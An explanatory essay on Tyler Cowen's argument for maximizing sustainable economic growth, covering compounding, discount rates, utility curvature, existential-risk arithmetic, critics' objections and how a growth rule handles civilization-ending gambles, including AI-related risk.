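# The Moral Case for Maximizing Sustainable Growth and Its Treatment of Existential Risk

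## Growth, discounting and existential risk explained

Economic growth is the rise over time in what a society produces. Economists usually measure it as the increase in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of a year's output. Most debate about growth is about how to get it and who gains from it. A smaller debate, spanning economics and moral philosophy, is about whether people have a duty to raise growth for the sake of future generations, and how that duty changes when the technologies that make societies richer could also destroy them.

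The economist Tyler Cowen makes a well-known case for such a duty in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), where he argues that societies should maximize sustainable economic growth while respecting human rights. Growth is sustainable when it can continue over the long run because it does not undermine a society's environment, institutions or survival. By growth he means growth in what he calls Wealth Plus, which adds leisure, household production and environmental amenities to GDP. The book became a reference point for people who think progress should be a moral priority. Many of them now work under the name "progress studies", which Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison coined in a 2019 article for *The Atlantic*.

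### Compounding

Growth compounds because each year's increase applies to a total that already contains the earlier increases. Over a century, income multiplies by about 2.7 at 1 percent annual growth and by about 7.2 at 2 percent. After two centuries the figures are about 7 and 52, so a difference too small to notice from year to year eventually produces two quite different societies.

In *The Case for the Longer Term*, an essay that sums up the book, Cowen writes that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standard of Mexico. He also notes that two extra percentage points of annual growth make income three times what it would otherwise have been after 55.5 years. He illustrates this kind of growth with the Crusonia plant, an imaginary plant that keeps growing forever, which he borrows from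 the Chicago economist Frank Knight. Cowen thinks a well-functioning modern economy is the nearest real thing to it.

People often confuse a higher growth rate with a one-time rise in the level of income. Suppose a country has an income of 100 that grows at 2 percent a year. One reform immediately raises income by 10 percent but doesn't change the growth rate. Income is then 110 today and about 797 after a century, compared with 724 without the reform, so the country is 10 percent ahead at both dates. Another reform has no immediate effect on income but raises the growth rate to 2.5 percent. Income overtakes the level under the first reform after about 20 years and reaches about 1,181 after a century.

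A rise in the level of income is equivalent to a jump forward in time. At 2 percent growth, a 10 percent rise means that the country reaches every later income about five years sooner. Economists who model growth and catastrophe often call this "acceleration", meaning that a society reaches the same levels of technology earlier.

Even a one-time gain in the level of GDP can matter for a long time if it lasts. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, discussed this with Cowen in *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments*, a September 2018 episode of Cowen's podcast. Wiblin recalled from his econometrics courses that shocks to GDP often look permanent in the data, which would give small changes today effects over an enormous stretch of time. Cowen's explanation was that people rarely lose a new idea once they have it, and that good institutions let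 them build on it. Raising the growth rate is a harder problem, however. Cowen writes that economists have a fairly good idea of which policies damage growth but much less of an idea of which ones would boost it significantly.

### The discount rate

The discount rate, the rate at which future welfare counts for less than present welfare, determines how much a gain two centuries away should count today. Because the rate compounds, at 5 percent a year one life now weighs as much as about 39 billion lives 500 years from now. At 1 percent it weighs as much as about 145, and at 0.1 percent fewer than two. The economist Kenneth Arrow noted in a lecture that even a modest rate leaves virtually no weight on deaths more than a few hundred years away. He also noted that governments do not treat nuclear waste this way. Rules that require a very small chance of a leak over ten thousand years make sense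 only if the people who wrote them hardly discounted at all.

Discounting welfare differs from discounting money. A firm values cash that arrives in 20 years less than cash today because today's cash could earn a return in the meantime. Cowen accepts this, but argues that well-being should be discounted at a rate of roughly zero. The rate need not be exactly zero in every circumstance, as long as the chance of a much better future carries decisive weight in present choices.

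Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, reports broad agreement among moral philosophers with Cowen's view that the rate of pure time preference should be zero. He suspects, however, that they reached this view by neglecting agent-relative reasons, which a person has because of their own ties, such as a parent's to a child. If people may favour their own children over strangers, perhaps a generation may favour itself and its near descendants. The economist Robin Hanson, in an Overcoming Bias post also titled *Stubborn Attachments*, objects that most people act as though they care little about the distant future, and that such preferences are not inconsistent. Someone can accept this observation about what people want and still think they ought to want something else.

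Some economists who reject impatience as a reason to discount still use a small positive rate because future people may not exist to benefit. In his review of the economics of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1 percent a year, which was also his estimate of the annual risk of extinction.

### The curvature of utility

An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The curvature of utility, which economists often write as γ (gamma), measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. *Why wait?* (2026) calls this relative risk aversion and defines it in an appendix as the percentage fall in marginal utility (the value of one more unit of consumption) for each 1 percent rise in resources. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

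The usual formula for the value of a level of consumption c is u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or the natural logarithm of c when γ is exactly 1. If c = 1 stands for a life no better than death, then people with 10, 100 and 1,000 times that consumption have these utilities:

- γ = 1: 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9
- γ = 2: 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999

When γ is 1, every tenfold increase in consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. Any γ above 1 puts a ceiling of 1/(γ − 1) on utility, so at γ = 2 the total can never pass 1. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) take 1.5 as a central estimate from the macroeconomic literature. That puts the ceiling at 2, and someone with 100 times the baseline consumption has already reached nine tenths of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also point out that, for a society choosing between speed and safety, the benefits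 of faster consumption growth come mostly in the short run when γ is above 1, while the losses from extinction last forever.

Cowen does not put his case in terms of γ, but one of his answers to Wiblin is consistent with a ceiling. When Wiblin asked whether technology might one day make human life a hundred or a thousand times better, Cowen doubted that this could be measured meaningfully and guessed that life could become about twice as good and quite a bit longer.

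Curvature also explains how a person can discount money but not welfare. Under a formula that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, the discount rate on consumption equals the discount rate on welfare plus γ times the growth rate. With growth at 2 percent, γ at 1.5 and no discount on welfare, an extra dollar of consumption loses 3 percent of its value each year because its recipients are getting richer.

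### Existential risk and the arithmetic of survival

Trammell and Aschenbrenner define existential risk as the risk that humanity dies out or suffers an equally total and permanent loss of welfare. The definition excludes wars and depressions, however terrible, from which people eventually recover.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that such a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. A civilization survives a century only if it survives every year of it, so if the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905. The chance of catastrophe within the century is therefore about 9.5 percent. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time, here 0.1 for the century, and the probability of survival is e to the power of minus the cumulative risk.

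The formula works just as well for short periods of high risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works through a hazard of 1 percent a month, which over a year gives a cumulative risk of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. The 1 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which has proposed it as an example of a legal maximum for the existential risk that each leading AI company may create. That maximum is 120 times the hazard rate Stern assumed for all causes combined.

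Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are much smaller. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural risk is less than one in 870,000 a year, based on the record of past catastrophes and the survival of other mammals. The debate about growth is therefore almost entirely about dangers that people create.

Over the long run, whether the hazard rate rises or falls matters more than its present size. Each row of the table starts from a rate of 0.1 percent a year and shows the probability that civilization survives for various lengths of time.

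| Path of the hazard rate | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Falls to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on | 93.3% | 78.7% | 63.0% | 0 |
| Halves every century | 93.0% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% |

In the middle row, the hazard falls every year, but too slowly for its sum to stay finite, so catastrophe is still certain eventually. Long-term survival requires a finite cumulative risk, and much of the later debate over the growth models is about whether anything in the real world would reduce the hazard fast enough.

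The table also shows why it matters whether a claim is about the risk in one period or about cumulative risk. If people eliminated all existential risk for the next hundred years and the hazard was constant afterwards, the chance of lasting a thousand years would rise only from 36.8 to 40.7 percent, and the chance of lasting forever would still be zero. If the hazard halves every century, doing so would raise the chance of lasting forever from 86.6 to 93 percent. The first mistake described in the philosopher David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) is to reason about cumulative risk when one's actions affect only one period's risk. He argues that this overstates the value of reducing the risk, by enough that the moral case for making it a priority may fail. The usual reply is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is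 high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace it to Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan and Toby Ord.

### From 1992 to 2026

The literature on discounting and the literature on existential risk and growth grew up separately, and Cowen has had a hand in both.

- 1992: Cowen and Parfit, in *Against the social discount rate*, argue against counting future people's welfare for less.
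- 2004 and 2007: Cowen publishes articles on what zero discounting implies for policy and on why the distant future matters.
- October 2018: Stripe Press publishes *Stubborn Attachments*. In January 2019 the online magazine Cato Unbound holds a symposium on it.
- September 2019: On Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog presents the first draft of a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who models existential risk as first rising and then falling as societies grow richer.
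- 2024: The economist Charles Jones publishes a model of how much existential risk to accept in return for AI-driven growth. Philip Trammell joins Aschenbrenner for a new version of the 2019 paper, which thanks Cowen for comments.
- March 2025: Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put an extinction hazard into a growth model of advanced AI.
- December 2025: Trammell and Aschenbrenner release a rewritten version, in which they look for the growth rate that minimizes risk. Marginal Revolution links to it with the comment "Self-recommending".
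- 2026: Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project call for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in frontier AI capability to give safety work more time. In November Gan publishes his model of what such rules could guarantee.

Growth matters so much in Cowen's argument because the future is long and the people in it count. AI may bring faster growth than any earlier technology, but it may also end that future, so anyone who wants growth for the sake of the long future has to ask how much risk of catastrophe, if any, to accept in order to have AI sooner. A rough comparison shows that the answer depends heavily on how long civilization would otherwise last. Reaching every level of prosperity ten years early is worth at most about ten years of life at the best standard the future would otherwise reach. A 1% chance of extinction means an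 expected loss of 1% of everything still to come, which is 100 years' worth if civilization would have lasted 10,000 years but only five if it would have lasted 500. When Wiblin asked him, Cowen's best guess was that some 10 billion people would live on Earth for centuries, though not for 50,000 years. The comparison assumes that going faster adds to the danger, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner dispute for technology in general.

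## Cowen's argument for maximizing sustainable growth

Cowen wrote *Stubborn Attachments* partly in reply to Derek Parfit, who had wondered in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) whether judging actions by their consequences could produce coherent advice for people or societies. Cowen admired the book but noticed that Parfit never discusses economic growth in it, and he came to think that growth would settle some of Parfit's puzzles. His own argument has five premises:

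- Many things have value in themselves, and happiness is only one of them.
- Over time, societies with more Wealth Plus have more of most of these things.
- The welfare of future people counts as much as the welfare of people alive today.
- Because growth compounds, a small but lasting gain in the growth rate eventually outweighs most other considerations.
- A few human rights are absolute, or nearly so, and they limit what anyone may do for the sake of growth.

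Cowen concludes that societies should make Wealth Plus grow as fast as it sustainably can without violating those rights.

### Many values and one measure

On Conversations with Tyler, Wiblin imagined a drug that made life ten times more enjoyable and did no lasting harm. Cowen answered that such a life might be no better, because the user would have more pleasure but less of everything else that matters.

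Cowen's case for growth depends heavily on pluralism. He concedes that utilitarians, who judge a society by its total welfare, have only modest reasons to want more wealth once people are comfortable. He thinks pluralists have compelling reasons, because richer societies also produce more creative work, give more people access to it, and tend to have kinder workplaces.

GDP is an imperfect guide because it covers what statisticians can easily measure. Cowen gives the example of a fast-food cheeseburger that sells for $4.89 but is worth less than that once the buyer considers its effect on their health. Cowen's Wealth Plus corrects some of these errors. In *Tyler Cowen's Gospel of Prosperity*, a 2018 interview for the magazine Reason, Cowen told Gillespie to think of it as "modified and improved GDP", which for many purposes behaves like ordinary GDP.

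That resemblance lets him use evidence about GDP. Coleman Hughes, who reviewed Cowen favourably in the online magazine Quillette, cites Steven Pinker's finding that GDP correlates with longevity, nutrition, peace, freedom, tolerance and reported happiness. The correlation doesn't show whether wealth causes these things or results from them. Cowen thinks both happen, since wealth pays for better government, which in turn makes a country richer.

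*Stubborn Detachment*, a hostile review in Current Affairs, gives the counterexample of Raimundo Brago Gomes, an Indigenous Brazilian who lived by fishing and growing his own food until a hydroelectric project forced him off his land. His state pension now leaves him about 50 cents a day after rent and electricity, while Brazil's GDP has gone up. This is a stronger objection to maximizing GDP than to maximizing Wealth Plus, which would count the lost harvests and surroundings. But Wealth Plus is still a theoretical concept, so a government trying to maximize it would mostly have to rely on GDP and could repeat the same mistake.

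### The Crusonia plant and conflicting interests

Almost every policy helps some people and hurts others, and economists disagree about how to add up the gains and losses. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a ranking for society can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

Cowen thinks it is easy to see that nearly everyone would be better off in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, or in today's Denmark than in the Denmark of 1930. He reasons that if a much richer society is better for almost everyone, then a society can endorse whatever choices lead there, even though it cannot rank most other policies.

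Cowen borrows the idea of the Crusonia plant, which never stops growing, from Frank Knight. He compares it with a lovelier plant that dies after a month and leaves no successors. However much someone admires the short-lived plant, the Crusonia plant's unending yield must eventually be worth more. His rule of thumb is that, when in doubt, people should pick the option that most resembles a Crusonia plant, and he thinks economic growth is the best candidate.

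Growth can also settle disagreements about values. Suppose a policy hurts some people now and brings a gain that grows at 2 percent a year. Two voters disagree because one gives the present loss five times as much weight as the other. The stricter voter will come to favour the policy about 81 years after the other does, and from then on they will agree. This works only if the gain keeps growing and each further increase still matters. In a talk for the Foresight Institute, Cowen claimed only that many trade-offs exist over five years and tend to fall away over decades.

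A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Cowen assumes everyone will agree on what Wealth Plus means, a kind of agreement that Arrow's theorem appears to rule out. I don't think the theorem refutes Cowen's argument, because it applies to methods that must work for every possible set of preferences, and he needs agreement only about very large differences in wealth.

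The objection is stronger when a society has to choose between two similar growth paths, one with more leisure and the other with more output, because people who value leisure differently will rank them differently.

The phrase "better for almost everyone" can also mislead, because policies change when people meet and have children. Most people in the richer future would be different individuals from those who would otherwise have lived, so few of them can say that the policy made them better off. On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen accepted this and said that he was comparing whole societies rather than individual lives, which made his view "a little oddly collectivist".

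### Why future people count as much

Cowen (2001), in *What is the Correct Intergenerational Discount Rate?*, quotes an example that he and Parfit use to argue against a social discount rate. A person who has just turned 21 learns that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert. At any positive discount rate, a trivial pleasure can outweigh a death that comes long enough afterward.

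Cowen allows a discount for risk when a benefit may never arrive, and one for wealth when its recipients will be richer, but he rejects a further discount for time alone.

His main argument starts from the fact that people who do not yet exist aren't waiting for anything. Impatience might justify discounting within a life, but nobody is worse off than a medieval peasant for having had to wait longer to be alive. Cowen then shows that treating the two cases differently leads to a contradiction. Suppose that in the year 2000 a government can pay for only one of two policies:

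- Safer disposal of nuclear waste will bring 100 units of welfare in 2020 to someone whose life begins in 2010.
- Old-age insurance will bring 110 units in 2020 to someone already alive.

If the government discounts only for the years in which the recipient is alive, it discounts the first benefit for 10 years and the second for 20. At 3 percent a year, the benefits are worth about 74 and 61, so the government chooses waste disposal. By 2019 both recipients are alive, the discounting is the same for both, and the government wishes it had chosen insurance.

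One solution is to discount across generations at the same positive rate, but this brings back the problem of Cleopatra's dessert. Cowen prefers to drop impatience altogether, even within a single life, though he describes this as a prima facie case rather than a proof. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) distinguish two main ways to choose a discount rate for public projects, one based on market prices and the other on ethics. Cowen takes the ethical approach, so his argument will not be decisive for someone who thinks governments should simply follow the market.

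### Acting without knowing the consequences

Giving distant people full weight makes our ignorance of an act's consequences a bigger problem. A driver who stops at a traffic light slightly shifts the timing of other people's days, and so changes which children they conceive. One of those children might be another Hitler. Cowen said on Conversations with Tyler that consequentialists have to ask whether this makes their whole doctrine incoherent.

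Cowen's answer to the "froth" of uncertainty about a policy's effects is to aim at benefits large enough to stand out above it. If the unpredictable effects of two policies are equally likely to be good or bad, they cancel out in expectation, and a large expected gain in growth decides between the policies. The same reasoning seems to apply to small benefits too, but Cowen says that people should not choose on the basis of small gains and losses. That claim needs a further reason, such as that people are often wrong about whether a small policy helps at all.

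Cowen concludes from this that people should be modest about their policy views. If one growth policy has a 2 percent chance of being the best and its rivals have 1 percent each, he thinks people should favour it without becoming dogmatic about it. He is more confident in recommending investment in good institutions and norms, because they are likely to help in many possible futures.

Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago who debated the book with Cowen, thinks this leaves people almost nothing to do. She argues that if people must serve a distant future they cannot foresee, the best they can do is keep things roughly as they are. Cowen replied that there is no reason to think the present system already maximizes sustainable growth. Eli Dourado, an economist in the same debate, suggested changes including looser zoning rules, more immigration, more basic research and laxer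 safety standards for new technologies.

Robin Hanson's review reduces Cowen's book to two claims, that people should care much more about the distant future and that promoting long-run growth is a robust way to help it. These claims are separable, because someone who doubts, as Hanson does, that people really want to care about the distant future can still support growth for their grandchildren's sake. They will, however, be less willing to give up much for it.

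### The limit that rights set

Cowen adds that some acts, such as torturing and killing innocent babies, are wrong even if they would increase growth. He told Wiblin on Conversations with Tyler that rights are a "placeholder" in the book, so that readers can accept the rest without becoming evil. He bases these rights on intuition and does not specify how far they extend.

Cowen also thinks that uncertainty makes rights easier to respect. His example was China's detention of up to a million people in camps in its northwest. Some officials might believe that the camps would bring stability and faster growth, but the violation is certain and the benefit is like a lottery ticket. Wiblin objected that the results of respecting rights are just as uncertain, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour either choice. Cowen then relied instead on the claim that some things are simply forbidden, so the rights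 premise needs a justification other than uncertainty.

Hughes worries that the list of rights could expand until it rules out most growth policies. People now speak, for example, of a right to internet access. Cowen leaves room for something like this, because he allows that people may have a right to help as well as a right not to suffer violence. An extensive right to help could require much of the redistribution he otherwise rejects.

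### What follows for redistribution

Cowen would redistribute wealth only up to the point that maximizes sustainable growth. He supports programs against malnutrition because well-fed children become more productive adults, and he told Gillespie that some redistribution is "a really good investment". He opposes transfers that discourage work. A poor family that loses benefits as it earns more can face a very high effective tax rate. High taxes on the rich may also discourage investment.

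Cowen's most radical proposal is to spend much less on the elderly and more on the young. He also rejects the conclusion of the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that anyone willing to ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should give most of their money to people in desperate need far away. Cowen thinks most people do more for the future by working hard, saving and raising children well, although in the Cato Unbound exchange he said that most of them should also give away at least a tenth of their income.

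Joshua Kim, a sociologist at Dartmouth College, told Cowen he would gladly give up some growth to improve community colleges and raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour, and asked why that was a mistake. Cowen answered that wise spending on education also raises growth, so the conflict is smaller than Kim supposed. Cowen had no comparable answer on the minimum wage.

Kim's deeper question was why people today should sacrifice for descendants who will be much richer anyway. Cowen has to reply that the descendants' extra gains are enormous. Whether they are depends on how policy affects growth and how much good the extra wealth does.

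### Does policy change the growth rate?

Cowen's most impressive figures depend on a policy changing the growth rate for a century or more, which many policies may not do. In the textbook model that Robert Solow published in 1956, a country that starts saving more grows faster for a while and then returns to its old growth rate at a higher level of income. South Korea, which Cowen offers as an example of compounding, grew so fast partly because it could adopt techniques that richer countries already had, and a country can grow this way only until it catches up.

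Cowen told Wiblin on Conversations with Tyler that China and India were basically free-riding on existing technology. He attributed perhaps one percentage point of recent world growth to new technology and most of the rest to better management and institutions. He also expects growth to come in spurts, as major inventions spread and run their course.

Cowen's best reply is that a higher level of income also lasts. He mentioned research suggesting that a region's prosperity in the year 500 helps to predict its prosperity now. Suppose a reform raises growth from 2 to 3 percent for 20 years, after which growth returns to 2 percent. Income stays about 22 percent higher than it would have been, and the country reaches every later level about ten years sooner. That is a large benefit to many people. But because the gap doesn't widen forever, the benefit no longer outweighs every competing consideration,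 and a society would have to weigh it against the reform's drawbacks, as it would for any other policy.

### Does growth keep improving lives?

In surveys, richer people within a country report being happier, but people in some poor countries also report high satisfaction. Cowen notes that Kenyans report more satisfaction with their health than Americans do, and concludes that people adjust their use of words to what they can reasonably expect. He adds on Conversations with Tyler that surveys leave out everyone who died because their society was too poor to save them. Both points suggest that surveys understate the benefits of wealth, although they apply most strongly to the escape from poverty.

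Further growth in a rich country is harder to defend this way. If the curvature γ is 1.5 and people today consume ten times the amount at which life is no better than death, a century of 2 percent growth raises each person's utility from 1.37 to 1.77. Growth at 2.5 percent raises it to 1.82, so the extra half point adds only about an eighth as much utility as the 2 percent growth does. With γ equal to 1, it adds about a quarter as much.

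Cowen accepts that greater future wealth is a reason to give extra goods less weight, but argues that the usual discounting formula is appropriate only for very small changes in a person's wealth. The calculation above avoids that problem by comparing levels of total utility, and the gains still shrink. Cowen therefore relies heavily on pluralism, because he needs discovery, art and freedom to keep gaining from wealth after comfort has stopped improving much. Wiblin suggested another possibility, that future technology will become better at turning wealth into welfare.

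### Who gets the gains?

Current Affairs cites research by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which found that most of the income from recent American growth has gone to the richest 1 percent of families. If that continued, a richer society might not be better for nearly everyone, and Cowen's answer to the problem of conflicting interests would fail.

Hughes defends Cowen with data on consumption. Over 80 percent of Americans below the poverty line have air conditioning and a mobile phone, and a consumption-based measure of poverty has fallen 90 percent since 1960. Globally, extreme poverty fell from 36 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 2015. Cowen, who treats the whole world as the relevant moral unit, adds that global income inequality had been falling for decades. These figures are good evidence that the poor have gained from growth, but they don't show that the poor would have gained less from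 slightly slower growth with more redistribution, the trade-off Kim had in mind.

Callard objects to how Cowen compares lives. To justify spending less on the elderly, Cowen suggests that the cost of replacing a person should have some influence on how much society spends to save one, much as nobody would pay $1 million to repair a house that costs $500,000 to rebuild. Callard answers that people, unlike houses, cannot replace one another. Cowen replies that governments have to make trade-offs between lives, so refusing to compare them doesn't help. Callard responds that a government can instead ask how much care it owes each person, as a teacher may owe every student comments on an outline but not on a full draft.

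She also noticed that Cowen's argument about the elderly has little to do with growth. People who know that society will look after them in old age may take more risks and contribute more to the economy. Whether spending on the elderly lowers growth is an empirical question that she says he doesn't address in the book.

### Animals

Cowen concedes that his framework gives little guidance on how to weigh human interests against those of other animals. Growth has brought factory farming and habitat destruction, and he does not claim it has been good for the animal kingdom as a whole. He responds that other philosophers haven't solved the problem either, and that utilitarians have no plausible way to compare human and animal welfare.

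That is a fair point about his rivals, but the concession damages his argument more than theirs. His solution to conflicting interests depends on a richer society being better for nearly everyone. If "everyone" includes animals, growth leaves a very large group worse off, and decades of compounding may harm them further. In the Foresight Institute talk, Cowen said that human and animal interests do not move together in simple ways, and that religious ideas of mercy may be a better starting point than utilitarianism.

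### What counts as sustainable?

The Cato Institute reviewer complains that Cowen leaves "sustainability" largely undefined. The term covers environmental amenities, which Wealth Plus already includes, and whatever a durable civilization requires. If a critic identifies a harmful kind of growth, a defender can therefore always reply that it was not sustainable, and the rule gives no independent way to check.

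The Current Affairs review argues that taking the word "sustainable" seriously would defeat Cowen's whole program, because production cannot grow forever on a finite planet. It quotes *Limits to Growth*, an environmental study, on the need for physical growth to end. But Wealth Plus measures value, which can rise while people use fewer materials, so the quotation does not settle the question. The review has a stronger case on climate change. Cowen treats moving coastal settlements as a large one-time cost that growth would eventually repay. The review puts the cost of moving even small towns in Louisiana and Alaska at around $100 million each, and the cost of moving the largest coastal cities in the tens of trillions of dollars.

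Cowen usually answers that growth and stability go together. The summary at the front of his book, reprinted by the free-market research institute AIER, describes wealthier societies as more stable. He told Wiblin on Conversations with Tyler that cleaner air in Beijing would make Chinese workers more productive, and that a country that stays poor risks conquest.

Cowen worries more about the possibility that progress doesn't last. He cites a database of sixty civilizations that lasted an average of about 403 years, or about 305 years for those since the fall of Rome. If history is cyclical, lasting gains are an illusion and the case for growth loses its main support. He argued to Wiblin that progress would still dominate an expected-value calculation if its probability were 63 percent. But he acknowledged that if the chance of sustained growth were only 1 percent, he would be asking people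 to stake everything on a small chance of a huge reward, as Pascal did in his wager for believing in God. Cowen also says that better institutions usually promote both growth and stability, but admits that his book offers no solution for cases in which the two conflict.

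## How the growth rule treats gambles with civilization

Growth and stability conflict most sharply when a single action could make a society much richer or destroy it. Eli Dourado put such a case to Cowen in January 2019, during the Cato Unbound symposium on *Stubborn Attachments*. He imagined an action with a 50 percent chance of instantly tripling the world's wealth and a 50 percent chance of ending human civilization. Expected wealth rises by 50 percent, a gain worth trillions of dollars, yet Dourado thought Cowen would call the gamble unethical. He asked which principle would justify refusing it, because the rule to maximize sustainable growth doesn't specify how much risk of total loss a society may accept.

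Dourado suggested two rules. A society could judge any gamble that might annihilate civilization by its worst outcome alone, which economists call minimax, and judge all other gambles by their expected value. Or it could build caution into Wealth Plus, with something like the curvature of utility. Cowen would then need a coefficient of social risk aversion, which sets how much expected wealth a society should give up to avoid risk. Dourado asked how Cowen would choose that number.

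Dourado doubted that Cowen would apply minimax to every risk, since that would make growth nearly impossible. But minimax also fails if a society applies it only to annihilation. It ignores probabilities, and a society that turns down every gamble might still perish in a nuclear war. The worst outcome is therefore the same whatever people do, so minimax can't rank their choices. Any usable version has to consider how likely the worst outcome is.

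Dourado also asked whether the right degree of caution depends on how many civilizations exist. Cowen's book describes the loss of an irreplaceable civilization as a much greater tragedy than the loss of one that makes way for another. Dourado reasoned that if the universe is full of civilizations, people should be closer to neutral about gambling with this one. In the exchange collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Callard, who denies that one person can replace another, says the same of civilizations. She argues that it may be good for a new civilization to arise after one dies, but that this doesn't make up for the loss. Another problem with Dourado's argument is that if there are infinitely many civilizations, destroying this one leaves the total unchanged, so by the same reasoning humanity's survival wouldn't matter.

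### Cowen's answer to Dourado

Cowen answered four days later in Cato Unbound, in *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility*, where he admitted that his book doesn't resolve conflicts between growth and stability. He expected such conflicts mainly in imaginary cases, and thought that in most cases that matter in practice, better institutions serve both aims.

He doesn't believe in maximizing "the expected value of civilization" and would place "special weight" on the costs of extinction. He would refuse to play double or nothing with the whole galaxy at odds of 51 to 49. He added that his arguments apply best to the "cone" of possible outcomes within current growth trajectories.

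That refusal is weak evidence of how cautious Cowen is, because his gamble raises expected value by only 2 percent. Someone who gives losing civilization w times as much weight as gaining a second one will refuse Cowen's gamble if w is above 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04. They will refuse Dourado's gamble, in which a win adds twice the present wealth, only if w is above 2. Cowen answered with his own example and never said whether he would take Dourado's gamble.

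Cowen uses expected value elsewhere, as in his answer to Wiblin about the chance that progress lasts. The decline he had in mind there was not extinction, so he can consistently use expected value for everything short of extinction and a more cautious rule for extinction itself. This is close to Dourado's first suggestion.

The "cone" further narrows the claim to futures that could follow from growth at roughly present rates. It excludes an overnight tripling of wealth, and it would also exclude a technology that might either multiply growth or end civilization, as some people expect of AI. For such choices, Cowen's reply to Dourado offers only the special weight.

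### Playing double or nothing repeatedly

A gamble with a 51% chance of doubling everything and a 49% chance of losing it all is slightly favorable to anyone who maximizes expected value. The problem comes when they keep staking everything, because each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 and the chance of survival by 0.51.

| Rounds | Size of civilization if it survives | Chance of survival | Expected value |
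|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 0.00014% | 1.49 |

After ten rounds the expected value is up about 22 percent, but only because there is a 1-in-840 chance of an enormous civilization. In the other 839 cases nothing is left. There is no natural place to stop, because the next round always raises the expected value by 2 percent, and someone who never stops is certain to lose everything.

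Cowen put this argument to Sam Bankman-Fried in January 2022 on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*. At the time, Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed later that year, and was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. He accepted Cowen's description of him as a fairly pure utilitarian, and said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare.

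Cowen then offered Bankman-Fried a 51 percent chance of a second Earth elsewhere and a 49 percent chance that everything would disappear. Bankman-Fried accepted on the assumption that the two Earths could never interact, since otherwise people might eventually have settled the second one anyway and the gain would be smaller. Cowen objected that repeated play would "St. Petersburg paradox" him into nonexistence, a reference to a coin-tossing game that has an infinite expected payoff but that hardly anyone would pay much to enter. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

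His answer is consistent. Anyone who thinks a second Earth is worth exactly as much as the first, and compares gambles only by their averages, has to accept every round. But it is hard to see why averages should decide this case. Following the average makes practical sense in a casino or an insurance business because gains and losses tend to even out over many trials, whereas here the first loss ends the series. A person can also be coherent without being neutral about risk. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should maximize the expected value of some measure of how good outcomes are, and that measure can rise more slowly than the number of Earths.

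Bankman-Fried himself said his framework becomes confusing when infinite happiness is possible, because comparisons of expected value stop working properly. Cowen recalled Parfit telling him that nobody had a good account of infinities. For example, if the bet is repeated endlessly, the expected value grows without limit while the chance that anyone survives falls to zero.

Gamblers avoid this kind of ruin by staking only part of their money. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets, someone with odds of 51 to 49 would stake 2 percent of their wealth each round. On Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander used this idea to argue that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is a 100 percent bet, which people should never make even when the odds are good. One reader objected that research consists of many small projects, so people can start small and do more if it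 goes well. This works when accidents stay local and people learn from them. But a project with some chance of ending civilization puts everything at risk, even if its budget is small.

Other readers pointed out that the Kelly criterion maximizes expected utility only for someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. This matters for Dourado's coefficient because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a society that valued its total wealth this way would refuse any avoidable chance of losing everything, no matter how small the chance or how large the prize.

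### What "special weight" could mean

Cowen's phrase could describe a cap on risk, a penalty for extinction or a strict priority for survival. Suppose a new technology would make a society 20 percent richer for as long as the society lasts, roughly the effect of an extra percentage point of annual growth for 20 years. Introducing it carries a one-time extinction risk of either 1 percent or 10 percent. The table shows when the society would go ahead under each reading.

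| Rule | 1 percent risk | 10 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected wealth | Yes (up 18.8% on average) | Yes (up 8% on average) |
| Cap total risk at 1 percent | Yes, but this uses up the allowance | No |
| Count the loss of civilization double | Yes | No |
| Count the loss of civilization 20 times | No | No |
| Put survival strictly first | Only if refusing is at least as dangerous | Only if refusing is at least as dangerous |

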